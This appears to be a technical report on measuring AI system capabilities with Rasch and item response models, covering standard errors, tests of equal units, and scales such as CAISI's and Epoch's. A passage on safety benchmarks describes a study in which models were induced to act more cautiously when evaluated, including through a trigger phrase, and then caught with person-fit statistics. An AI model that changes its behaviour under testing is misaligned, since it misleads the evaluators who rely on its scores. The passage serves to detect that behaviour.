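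Another approach is to include the dependence in the Rasch equation. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) studies language models that mark students' answers. It gives each language model an extra effect, called a testlet effect, for each group of related answers. To check the estimates, it simulates new data from the fitted statistical model, fits the model again to those data, and compares the results with the original values.

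### Prompts, scaffolds and judges

The prompt and scaffold usually stay the same throughout a test, so their effect does not average out over items. Suppose that switching between reasonable prompts changes a system's ability by a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. With 100 matched items and one prompt, the combined standard error is 0.36, and with 1,000 items it is still 0.31. Averaging over several prompts would reduce it much more than adding items does.

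Whether variation between scaffolds counts as error depends on the claim. A company that will use only one scaffold can hold it fixed, but a claim about the underlying language model needs results from several. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) estimates the effects of such settings, including access to web search, in a mixed model with a random effect for each prompt.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between language-model judges adds an error term that collecting more items can't reduce.

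### Misfit

Rasch software often enlarges the standard error when answers do not fit the model. *Which Standard Error?* gives the usual rule:

"real" standard error = standard error × max(1, √infit).

Infit is the sum of squared differences between answers and their predicted probabilities p, divided by the sum of p(1 − p). It is about 1 when the data fit the model. An infit of 1.44 would increase the standard error by 20%. Winsteps' *Standard errors* states that misfit is the only noticeable reason for increasing the standard error, except on very short tests.

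*Which Standard Error?* describes the "real" standard error as an upper bound, which is too optimistic for AI benchmarks because infit can completely miss dependence between answers. If a system answers equally difficult items once each, infit at its maximum likelihood ability is always 1, even if all the items are copies of the same question.

The choice of statistical model can add further error. *On the Choice of the Item Response Model for Scaling PISA Data* compared 11 models on data from the PISA school tests. After fixing the item parameters, it put the abilities from each model on a common scale (mean 500, standard deviation 100), then included the differences between models in the uncertainty. AI evaluators could do the same, although agreement among similar statistical models would not prove that any of them is right.

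### Few systems and thousands of items

AI benchmarks often have thousands of items but only a few dozen systems. To study the consequences, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, 2026) simulated response matrices under three item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks. They covered 18,000 conditions with four methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (which draws parameter values from their posterior distribution), variational inference (a faster approximation to that distribution) and a neural network. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well each method recovered rankings, predicted performance and item characteristics.

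Jiang and colleagues found that the classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled better could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few systems or their abilities were not normally distributed.

Adding items may not solve this problem. In simulations in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), more items improved the ability estimates but barely improved the estimates of difficulty and discrimination. Each new item gives more information about the systems but also has its own unknown parameters. The standard program mirt failed at 2,000 and 5,000 items, which can happen when nearly all systems get the same result on an item or when two items have almost identical results.

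Estimates of an item's difficulty are even less reliable when systems' abilities cluster above and below its level. If 12 systems of known ability are all at the item's level, the standard error of its difficulty is 0.58 logits. If six are two logits below and six are two logits above, the standard error rises to 0.89. Methods that assume normally distributed abilities also misrepresent the second case, because a normal distribution puts most systems near the middle, where there are none.

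Two-parameter models are especially vulnerable. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an attempt to fit one to 15 systems. The fit did not converge and gave abilities from −15.9 to 11.1, even though the method penalised extreme discriminations.

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value. It can be poor even when the estimated ranking is accurate. A stretched scale can preserve the ranking while its intervals miss most of the true abilities, so evaluators need to check the intervals separately, for example by simulating many datasets and comparing the stated standard errors with the actual spread of the estimates. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind.

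### What each method holds fixed

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Information formula | The system's answers, as the Rasch model predicts | Items, difficulties, settings and the model |
| Bootstrap over items | Which items are in the test | Systems and settings; also difficulties, unless the analyst estimates them again |
| Bootstrap over systems | Which systems calibrate the items | Items, the scored system's recorded answers and settings |
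| Posterior interval | All parameters with a prior distribution | Observed data, settings, priors and the form of the model |

A bootstrap over items repeatedly draws items with replacement from the benchmark and re-estimates the ability each time. The spread of these estimates reflects item-sampling error when the items are independent. If the items come in groups, the analyst should draw whole groups. The bootstrap fails for a perfect score because every resample is also perfect, so the spread is zero.

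To bootstrap over systems, the analyst recalibrates the items on each resample and then rescores the system of interest. Drawing systems individually assumes they are independent. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that 1,000 entries on a public leaderboard contained only 869 distinct systems and 50 combinations of model family and size. Resampling whole families would usually give wider and more realistic intervals.

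A simpler check is to leave out one system at a time and re-estimate the difficulties. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) did this with 12 systems and correlated the new difficulties with the originals. Such correlations tend to be high because each new calibration still uses 11 of the 12 systems. They also can't show whether the scale has stretched, since doubling every difficulty leaves a correlation unchanged.

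A posterior interval can include calibration error if the analyst estimates abilities and difficulties together, but it covers only the parameters that the calculation allows to vary. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds uncertainty to the final layers of a neural item response model and holds the earlier layers fixed. Even with the earlier layers' uncertainty left out, it could reliably distinguish only a small fraction of the pairs among 12 language models.

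A bootstrap that compares two systems on the same items should draw the same items for both in each resample and record the difference between the systems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that noise the systems share then cancels.

### Using estimated abilities in later analyses

Researchers also use ability estimates to study prices, growth rates and other quantities. Treating the estimates as exact can bias the results and make their intervals too narrow. If true abilities have a variance of 1 and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.5, a regression on the estimates recovers only 80% of the true slope.

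Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, ran into this problem when measuring how quickly AI prices fell at constant capability. He estimated the capability of 782 AI systems from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a two-parameter model for continuous scores. The standard errors had a median of 0.135 but ranged from 0.033 to 3.337. He then regressed the logarithm of price per token on capability and month, with three treatments of the error:

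| Treatment of capability | Annual fall in log price | 95% interval | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.59 to 1.19 | 59% |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.43 to 1.07 | 53% |
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 40% |

Regression calibration moves each estimate towards the average for systems that entered the market in the same month, and moves imprecise estimates furthest. With Zhu's figures, an estimate with the median standard error keeps about 94% of its distance from that average, while one with a standard error of 1 keeps 22%.

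For the plausible-values treatment, Zhu drew 20 possible capability values for each system, repeated the analysis with each set and combined the results, so the final interval includes the uncertainty in capability. But he drew the values from benchmark scores alone, which weakens the estimated relationship between capability and price. In his data, the slope was 61% of the one from the exact treatment. A better version would use prices when drawing the values, or estimate capability and its relationship to price together.

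Zhu does not know which treatment is correct. Ordinary random error flattens a slope, so regression calibration should have made the slope steeper. Instead, the median slope fell from 1.00 to 0.82, which suggests that the errors do not follow the pattern the method assumes.

The intervals also omit different sources of uncertainty. Zhu's bootstrap resamples price listings, so the intervals for the exact and regression-calibration treatments include no uncertainty about capability. None of the three intervals includes uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks that link old and new systems. When Zhu removed six of the ten linking benchmarks because their difficulty seemed to change over time, the rate with the exact treatment fell from 0.89 to 0.38, far outside its original interval.

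### What to report with a standard error

The statement "an ability of 1.40 logits with a standard error of 0.20" omits what would vary if someone repeated the measurement. A clearer report would read, "The standard error is 0.12 for new runs of the same 200 tasks and 0.20 for new tasks from similar repositories, both with the same scaffold and with difficulties fixed at values from 40 systems." It should also state where zero is, which statistical model the analyst used and how well it fitted, how many runs each task had, and how the analysis treated related tasks and related systems. If the main claim is that one system is better than another, the report should give the standard error of the difference.

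Readers who want to answer a different question need the underlying data. Cheng and Yuan recommend publishing the variances and covariances of the item estimates so that others can include calibration error. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation requires results for individual items. With the complete response matrix, including repeated runs and the source of each task, readers can resample the items or systems themselves.

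## Can the equal-unit claim be tested on AI data?

Researchers can test the equal-unit claim more directly on AI systems than on people. The claim rests on the cancellation axioms, which concern the order of success probabilities across pairings of systems and items. A person's probability of solving an item cannot be observed, but an evaluator can estimate an AI system's by running it on the item many times. But as of October 2026, no published study appears to have checked double cancellation this way. The evidence so far comes from weaker tests, which the data from several benchmarks fail.

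### Running a system many times

The argument in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook depends on repeated answers being independent. A person who gets the same question twice may remember it, learn from it or be tired the second time, so the second answer is not independent of the first. A language model that keeps nothing between conversations and samples its answers at random starts from the same state every time. If it succeeds in k of T runs, k/T estimates its probability of success, and a larger T makes the estimate more precise. Doing this for each system on each item gives a table of probabilities to which the axioms apply directly. The check does not presuppose the Rasch model, because it does not require grouping test-takers by total score, as Perline and colleagues had to.

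*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this premise. The study took 50 answers per question from the language model Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks and split them into blocks. Two blocks of 20 answers to the same question resembled each other more than blocks from different questions did. The test is modest, but this result is what one would expect if each question had a stable success rate for that model.

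Some settings remove the randomness or the independence. At temperature zero, a language model always picks its most likely next word, so nearly every success rate is 0 or 1 and the table contains no information about spacing. A higher temperature restores the variation but may also change the success rates, so the scale describes the system at that temperature. If several items share one conversation, an answer can influence the next one, so each run needs a new conversation. An agent that saves notes between runs is much like a person who has seen the question before. Wiping the notes makes the runs independent, but the results then describe the agent without its memory.

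Repeated runs with one prompt also leave out variation between prompts. An evaluator who draws a new wording for each run instead estimates the average probability over all wordings.

### How many runs does a test need?

In the earlier 3×3 example, double cancellation failed because one pairing had a success rate of .50 and another had .55. With n runs for each, the standard error of the difference is

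√((.50 × .50 + .55 × .45)/n) = √(.4975/n).

The difference of .05 equals two standard errors at about 800 runs per cell. Even then, the observed difference would exceed two standard errors only half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,600 runs per cell. With 20 runs per cell, the observed rates in the example would show the violation only about a quarter of the time.

At 800 runs per cell, a 3×3 table needs 7,200 runs, and a grid of 50 systems by 100 items needs four million. This may be feasible for short questions, but not for agent tasks that take hours. Comparisons near the ceiling also need more runs. Separating success rates of .50 and .75 takes 28 runs per cell, while separating .97 and .99 takes 390, though both gaps are about 1.1 logits.

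A test of the whole grid can use far fewer runs per cell. With 20 runs, a cell with a true rate of .50 has a standard error of 11 percentage points. But averaging the squared departures from an additive model over 5,000 cells would detect departures with a typical size of just over two points. This test takes 100,000 runs instead of four million, although it would not show which cells depart from the model.

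### Order-restricted Bayesian tests

The psychometrician George Karabatsos introduced a test in 2001 that allows for sampling error. Ben Domingue later improved it and released the software package *Implementation of a Method to Check the Cancellation Axioms*. The check works as follows:

1. Count the attempts and successes in each cell. With human data, each row is a group of people with the same total score, and the package leaves out groups of fewer than ten by default.
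2. Choose a 3×3 sub-table. A grid of 50 systems by 100 items contains about 3.2 billion of them, so the program takes a sample or uses only neighbouring rows and columns.
3. Estimate the nine probabilities of success, allowing only values that satisfy the axioms. This gives a range of plausible values for each cell, normally a 95% range.
4. Record a violation if the observed success rate lies outside its range.
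5. Repeat for other sub-tables and average the violation rates.

Suppose the axioms require one cell's rate to be at least as high as another's, but the observed rates are .50 and .55, respectively. The closest values that satisfy the requirement are .525 for both. With 20 runs per cell, this adjustment is well within chance variation. With 800 runs per cell, the standard error of the combined rate is .0125, so each observed rate is two standard errors from it.

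Some violations will occur by chance even in perfectly additive data, so the analyst should compare the violation rate with the rate in simulated Rasch data of the same size. A high pass rate on small tables is weak evidence of equal units because the test is easy to pass. The nine cells of a 3×3 table with consistently ordered rows and columns and no ties can be ordered in 42 ways, and only six of these violate double cancellation. If all 42 were equally likely, 86% of tables would pass.

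Domingue's package gives violation rates of about 9% for the parole data that Perline and colleagues analysed and about 4% for the Danish recruits. Perline and colleagues found higher rates, 24% and 11%, but they counted failed sub-tables, whereas the package counts cells outside a 95% range.

*Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) tested the improved method in simulations and applied it to a reading test designed to have equal units. Domingue's 2012 dissertation of the same title reports that an existing test scale seemed to satisfy the axioms under Karabatsos's original method but failed under the improved one, so a pass can depend on how sensitive the method is. In some of the dissertation's simulations, applying the Rasch model to data that don't fit it compressed differences at the lower end of the scale, but the effect on evaluations of schools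 and teaching programmes was small.

Other work extends the statistical methods. Karabatsos (2005), in *The exchangeable multinomial model as an approach to testing deterministic axioms*, proposed a general Bayesian framework for testing axioms of choice and measurement. Karabatsos (2018), in *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood*, used an approximation in place of a likelihood that is too hard to compute. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* studies how well Domingue's method separates Rasch from non-Rasch data at the sample sizes usual in education and psychology. AI evaluations typically have far fewer test-takers, but repeated runs can make up for some of the shortage.

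### An additive model with a free curve

Stanford AIMS Lab also describes a test based on Scheiblechner's model, which keeps the difference θ − β but estimates the curve from the data. The analyst starts with rough abilities and difficulties, for example from a Rasch analysis, and sorts all the cells by θ − β. Isotonic regression then finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. Where the observed rates fall, it averages neighbouring values, so rates of .20, .40, .30 and .60 become .20, .35, .35 and .60. The analyst then adjusts the abilities and difficulties to improve the fit and refits the curve, repeating both steps until the results settle.

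The remaining differences between observed and fitted rates test additivity. If additivity holds, run-to-run variation alone should give them a variance of about p(1 − p)/T. If two cells have the same θ − β but success rates of .80 and .40 over hundreds of runs, no single curve can fit both, and the system must be unusually good or bad at one of the items.

If the free curve fits well where the Rasch model fitted badly, only the logistic shape was wrong, and the scale still has equal units. But a free curve always fits the data used to draw it at least as well as the logistic curve, so a smaller error is weak evidence by itself. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends comparing the free curve with the two-parameter model, which breaks additivity by giving each item its own slope. The comparison works best on runs that neither model was fitted to. If the separate slopes still improve the predictions,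 the unit of ability differs between items.

The more common comparison, between the Rasch model and the two-parameter model, can be misleading. Suppose every item on a multiple-choice test has a 25% chance of a lucky guess, and success otherwise follows the same curve:

P(success) = .25 + .75/(1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

This probability depends only on θ − β and always rises with it, so the test is perfectly additive. But consider systems at θ = 0 and θ = 1:

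| | Item at β = 0 | Item at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at θ = 0 | 62.5% | 33.9% |
| Success rate at θ = 1 | 79.8% | 45.2% |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.86 | 0.47 |

A two-parameter analysis would estimate that the hard item discriminates about half as well as the easy one. With enough data, it would reject the Rasch model even though the scale has equal units.

### Fit statistics for items and systems

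Most Rasch analyses rely on fit statistics, which need only one answer per cell. Infit, introduced above as a reason to enlarge the standard error, gives little weight to items far from a system's ability. Outfit divides each squared residual by its expected variance and takes the plain average, so surprising answers to very easy or very hard items affect it strongly. A failure on an item with a 50% chance of success adds 1 to the sum, while a failure on one with a 98% chance adds 49. On a nearly saturated benchmark, a single grading error can therefore dominate a leading system's outfit.

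Correlations between residuals can reveal dependence that these averages miss. If systems that do unexpectedly well on one item also tend to do unexpectedly well on another, the two items may share a source text or require a second ability. A principal component analysis of the residuals can detect such patterns across many items. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a Rasch study of survey questions about computers and mobile devices, compares the largest component with a conventional limit of 1.5 and with the values expected under its fitted model. It doesn't treat any single cutoff as decisive, which is sensible for AI data too because chance patterns are larger when there are few systems.

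Person-fit statistics do the same for test-takers. The statistic l_z takes the log-likelihood of a system's answers at its estimated ability, subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation. In the earlier example with items at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a system that solves four of the five has an estimated ability of 1.93 whichever item it fails. If it fails the hardest item, l_z is 0.7. If it fails the easiest, l_z is −2.8, because that pattern is about 55 times less likely, and there is good reason to look at the answers.

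### What a failed test implies

The consequences depend on which condition fails:

| Result | What the data still support | What they no longer support |
|---|---|---|
| Systems change order from item to item | Comparisons on a named group of items | A single ranking by ability |
| Order is consistent, but double cancellation fails | A single ranking | Equal units |
| The logistic curve fails, but a free curve fits | A single ranking and equal units | The total score as a full summary |

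A failed test applies only to the systems and items in the grid. Mathematics items might form an additive scale even if mathematics and coding items together do not. Similarly, a scale that works for one family of language models might fail when another family is added.

Removing the misfitting items may fix the problem if they have wrong answer keys, but it can also make noise look like measurement. Suppose 20 systems answer 1,000 items by tossing a coin, so none has any ability. An item's correlation with the total score will be near zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If an analyst keeps the 50 items with the highest correlations, those correlations will average nearly 0.5. The kept items will correlate with one another at about 0.22 on average, and the usual reliability formula will give a value above 0.9, so the systems will appear to differ widely in ability.

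New runs would expose this mistake immediately, because the differences between the systems would vanish, but they would not expose every mistake of this kind. If a few systems have lasting quirks and the analyst keeps the items that happen to match a simple ordering of them, that ordering will reappear in every run. The analyst therefore also needs to test the selected items on systems that were not used to select them. A written definition of the ability also helps. *Rating the Raters* describes Rasch measurement as starting with an explicit account of the property and how it varies, which gives the analyst a reason other than fit for including or excluding an item.

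### Evidence from flawed benchmark questions

The best-known use of Rasch predictions on AI data is to search for invalid questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Rasch model's property that success on every item becomes more likely as ability rises. Two quantities that both rise with ability can't have a negative covariance, so no two items should be negatively correlated in a large and varied group of systems. Each item should also correlate positively with the total score.

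Truong and colleagues calculated three statistics from these predictions for nine benchmarks, using 40 to 91 language models for each. To choose questions for expert review, they ranked them by average tetrachoric correlation, a measure of association for yes/no data. The experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark and found up to 84% of them invalid.

Some of the defects can make a better system score worse. One prompt in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench asks for a negative stereotype of a South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company, using the slang word for a woman. Systems that took the word literally wrote harmless stories about birds and got better safety scores. In a Thai examination, text-recognition software had misread a seven as a three in the correct answer.

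The baseline for the 84% precision is the share of invalid questions in a random sample. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reviewers found that about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid, mostly because the automatic grader rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. A random sample of 50 would therefore contain about 15 invalid questions. The method was also less precise on GSM8K when it used fewer language models or more similar ones, so Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

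Since the two-parameter model also predicts positive correlations, a benchmark could pass every one of these checks and still lack equal units.

### Do systems keep their order from item to item?

The closest thing to a cancellation test on AI systems is a study by Hu and colleagues, who collected 20 answers per question from each language model. For each benchmark, they ranked six models by overall performance. They then tested whether each question's success rates were compatible with probabilities that never fall from the weakest model to the strongest. They used isotonic regression to find the best-fitting rates in that order, measured how much worse these fitted than the raw rates, and flagged the question if the difference was unusually large.

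The table gives the percentage of questions flagged at the 5% level for two families of language models and a mixed group:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science) | 56.3% | 48.2% | 57.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 31.8% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 25.3% | 25.8% | 37.0% |
| PopQA (short factual answers) | 20.0% | 20.3% | 27.5% |
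| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.9% | 3.8% | 28.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% |

Even if every question followed the common order, the test would flag up to about 5% by chance. MATH comes close to this rate in all three groups. GSM8K comes close only for Qwen2.5, and many of its questions reverse the order when the models come from different families. About half the GPQA questions fail, even though the test, with 20 runs, can detect only large reversals. For these systems, GPQA lacks the consistent order that an equal-unit scale requires.

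The causes of the reversals are less clear. Hu and colleagues found incorrect answers, duplicate options and scoring errors among the flagged questions, but a model's special strengths can also cause a reversal. On multiple-choice tests, weak models may consistently favour one option, which would help them on some questions and hurt them on others. There are also statistical reservations, because the study ordered the models using the same questions it then tested, and its method does not guarantee a false-positive rate of 5%.

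This study tests only whether systems keep the same order on each item, which is half of single cancellation. It does not test the order of the items or the spacing between systems. Stanford AIMS Lab shows a table of 50 language models and 100 items, sorted so that successes gather in one corner. The table is only an illustration because each cell has just one answer, and a two-parameter model would produce a similar table.

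### One planning ability or two?

If a set of tasks requires two abilities, it may have no common scale at all. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, investigated this with ACPBench Hard, which has 1,040 planning problems of eight types. They tested 11 language models under different conditions, including direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and an agent that could write notes to files. They compared a Rasch-type model with one ability against models with two to four. The version they preferred multiplies two chances of success:

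P(success) = σ(θ₁ − β₁) × σ(θ₂ − β₂),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). A system needs both abilities, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other.

This equation is incompatible with a common unit, because on an additive scale two items that are equally hard for one system must be equally hard for every system. Suppose one item has difficulties of 0 and −4 for the two abilities, and another has difficulties of −4 and 0. A system with both abilities at 0 solves each item 49% of the time. If its first ability rises to 2, it solves the first item 86% of the time but the second only 50%.

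Huang and colleagues found that the first ability rose with model size and step-by-step reasoning. It mattered most for checking whether an action is possible and predicting its result. The second ability, which mattered most for deciding whether a state or action can ever be reached, barely changed.

The statistical evidence for two abilities is weaker than it looks. Adding the second ability raised accuracy on held-out answers from 84.7% to 86.1% and improved the predicted probabilities. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, also favoured two abilities. So did the stricter Bayesian criterion (BIC), but the published values imply that its formula used a sample size of nine. The BIC would favour one ability if the sample size were 11, the number of language models, or the much larger number of answers.

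The study also reports that a model that adds the two abilities gave little improvement. This is expected because the formula gives both abilities the same weight on every item, so their sum is a single ability. A fairer alternative would let the weights vary by item. Part of the product formula's improvement could also come from its curve, which isn't logistic. The held-out results count against a simple Rasch scale for planning, but they don't establish how many abilities there are.

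### Safety benchmarks and unexpected answers

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found problems within and between safety benchmarks. Within all eight, likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination, and the estimated discriminations varied roughly tenfold. Guessing is unlikely to explain this, because adding a guessing floor improved the Akaike criterion on only one benchmark. But they did not test an additive model with a free curve, and they collected only one answer per item at temperature zero, so their data can't be used to check the cancellation axioms directly.

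Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each language model's ability on each benchmark and looked for common factors. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A stricter model therefore tends to score higher than others on items that reward refusing and lower on items that reward answering. Combining these items into one safety scale would violate single cancellation, and correcting the answer keys would not remove the conflict.

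Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used person fit to look for models that behave differently when they know they are being tested. They told language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every HarmBench item or only on some. An l_z threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models flagged 90% of the runs where the model was told to be cautious only in its weakest category of harm and 97% of those where a trigger phrase switched the caution on, but only 35% of the runs where it was told to be cautious on every item.

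Uniform caution is harder to detect because it mostly shifts a model's estimated ability, by a median of 1.69 units. The pattern of answers remains plausible, like that of a model that is always strict. Comparing the estimate with an earlier one caught 84% of these runs, and using both checks caught at least 94% of runs of every type. The comparison requires a trustworthy earlier estimate, which an evaluator won't have for a new system.

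## Which published AI capability scales work this way, and what does one unit mean?

At least six published scales use the Rasch equation or a close relative of it. Two are true Rasch scales. CAISI uses one in its government evaluations, and *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) fits the other to agent tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each benchmark its own slope. The other three scales tie their unit to something outside the test results. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) and the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, both use the time a person needs for a task. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses bits.

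| Scale | Source of the difficulties | Slope | Zero | One unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI scale | AI results on each task | Same for all tasks | Not stated | 1/400 of a tenfold change in odds |
| *Messier* scale | AI results on each task | Same for all tasks | Average system | 2.72 times the odds |
| Epoch index | AI scores on each benchmark | One per benchmark | Set by two reference systems | 1/20 of the gap between them |
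| METR time horizon | Human working time | One per system | One minute, on a logarithmic axis | A doubling of human time |
| *BRIDGE* scale | AI results on each task | One per task | Convention | 2.26 times the human time |
| Bits | Cost of a hint to a reference model | One per system | Zero bits | A doubling of search effort |

### The CAISI scale

CAISI fits the Rasch model, which it calls the one-parameter logistic (1PL) model, and chose it because it is simple and predicts accurately. The model gives every task the same discrimination. As on the Elo scale, 400 points is a tenfold change in the odds, so one logit is about 174 points. The "threefold" change for 200 points is rounded from 3.16, the square root of ten. CAISI calls the result an Elo score, although it comes from separate tests rather than head-to-head contests. CAISI does not state where it puts zero.

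CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published these scores with 95% intervals in May. The last two columns follow from the scores, on the assumption that the errors are independent:

| System | Score | Lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 460 ± 40 | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 199 ± 39 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | – | 1 |
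| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | −51 ± 54 | 0.75 |

GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini could be equally capable.

If the Rasch model held exactly, GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek would make its odds of success 14 times DeepSeek's on every task. Average scores should differ by less, because tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for both systems barely affect the gap. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek 46%, which fits a 460-point lead if the puzzles' difficulties were normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 2.5 logits. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 81% and 74%, and the same lead would require a standard deviation of about 11 logits. A spread that wide is hardly credible, since a system 11 logits above a task would fail it once in 60,000 attempts. The 460-point lead is therefore an average of larger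 leads on some benchmarks and smaller leads on others.

The average depends on how CAISI weights the data, which came from 35 systems on 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain, so a task in a small benchmark counts for more. In mathematics, each of the 30 problems in OTIS-AIME 2025 has 1.9 times the weight of each of the 58 problems in SMT 2025. With unequal weights, a system's unweighted total score no longer determines its estimated ability, and 1/√I no longer gives the standard error.

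Some tasks also produce partial scores. In PortBench, a system rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. The Rasch equation covers a system that succeeds in 78% of its attempts, but not a program that passes 78% of its tests. CAISI does not explain how it handles partial scores.

CAISI does not state how it calculated the intervals. An interval of ±28 points implies a standard error of 0.08 logits. If the task difficulties were known, about 590 tasks at the system's own level would give this precision. The benchmarks include 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 285 cyber challenges, so random variation in the system's answers could explain the interval's whole width. If so, the interval does not include uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks.

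### From points to months

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier. It gave no formula for this figure, but there are two natural ways to calculate it. One is to find a US system with the same ability and compare release dates. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The other is to fit a line to the ability of each country's leading systems over time, then divide the vertical gap between the lines by the points gained per month. CAISI fitted such lines by least squares and reported that the US frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

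If GPT-5 is at about 800 points, the US frontier gained 199 points in the roughly six months up to the release of Claude Opus 4.6, or about 33 points a month. At that rate, a statistical error of 28 points equals less than one month of progress.

The choice of benchmarks matters much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, the lag was eight months. The two lags would be about the same if a single ability governed all the tasks. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. But the interval of ±28 points does not account for error from the choice of benchmarks.

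CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) used the same equation with 35 systems and 15 benchmarks. It reports the nearest US system rather than a lag in months. That system was GPT-5.2 (December 2025) for overall capability and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) for cyber capability. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so these comparisons imply lags of about six and four months.

CAISI fitted the cyber scale separately, so it has its own zero, and one can't subtract a system's cyber score from its overall score. Scores from the May and July reports may not be comparable either, because the July assessment lists no benchmark for abstract reasoning and adds a new one for cyber, and CAISI does not mention anchoring the new scale to the old one.

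The July charts show a trend line for each country with a 95% Working–Hotelling band, which contains every straight line consistent with the data at that confidence level. CAISI fitted the lines only to systems that beat all earlier ones from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1. The band is wider than an ordinary interval for a single date because it covers all dates at once. Its width depends on how far the leading systems scatter around the line, so an error that moved all of them together would not widen it. Test settings can also cause errors. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it, a difference that an interval calculated from answers to one prompt can't cover.

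### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch works with one average score per system and benchmark, not with results on individual tasks. Its equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic curve of the Rasch equation, C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of items. According to Liu and colleagues, Epoch finds the values by least squares, with a penalty on extreme estimates. Least squares treats an error of five percentage points the same at a score of 50% as at 95%, although the second error is much larger in logits.

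Two reference systems set the scale's zero and unit. GPT-5 is at 150 (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, *Frontier Lag*), and an earlier system is at 130, so one point is a twentieth of the capability gap between them. A point does not correspond to a fixed change in odds. Ten extra points multiply the odds corresponding to the expected score by 2.7 on a benchmark with α = 0.1, and by 20 on one with α = 0.3.

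The free slopes put the index outside the Rasch family, as unequal discrimination between items would. But Epoch would need free slopes even if every task fitted the Rasch model, because a benchmark with a wide range of difficulties has a flatter average curve than one whose tasks are equally difficult. If the difficulties are normally distributed, the slope is about 0.65 instead of 1 when their standard deviation is 2 logits, and about 0.39 when it is 4 logits. Average scores alone therefore can't show whether benchmarks have different slopes because their tasks differ in discrimination or because their ranges of difficulty differ.

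An analyst who has only average scores can resample the benchmarks to see how much the index depends on them, but can't resample the tasks inside each benchmark. The index's confidence interval therefore leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

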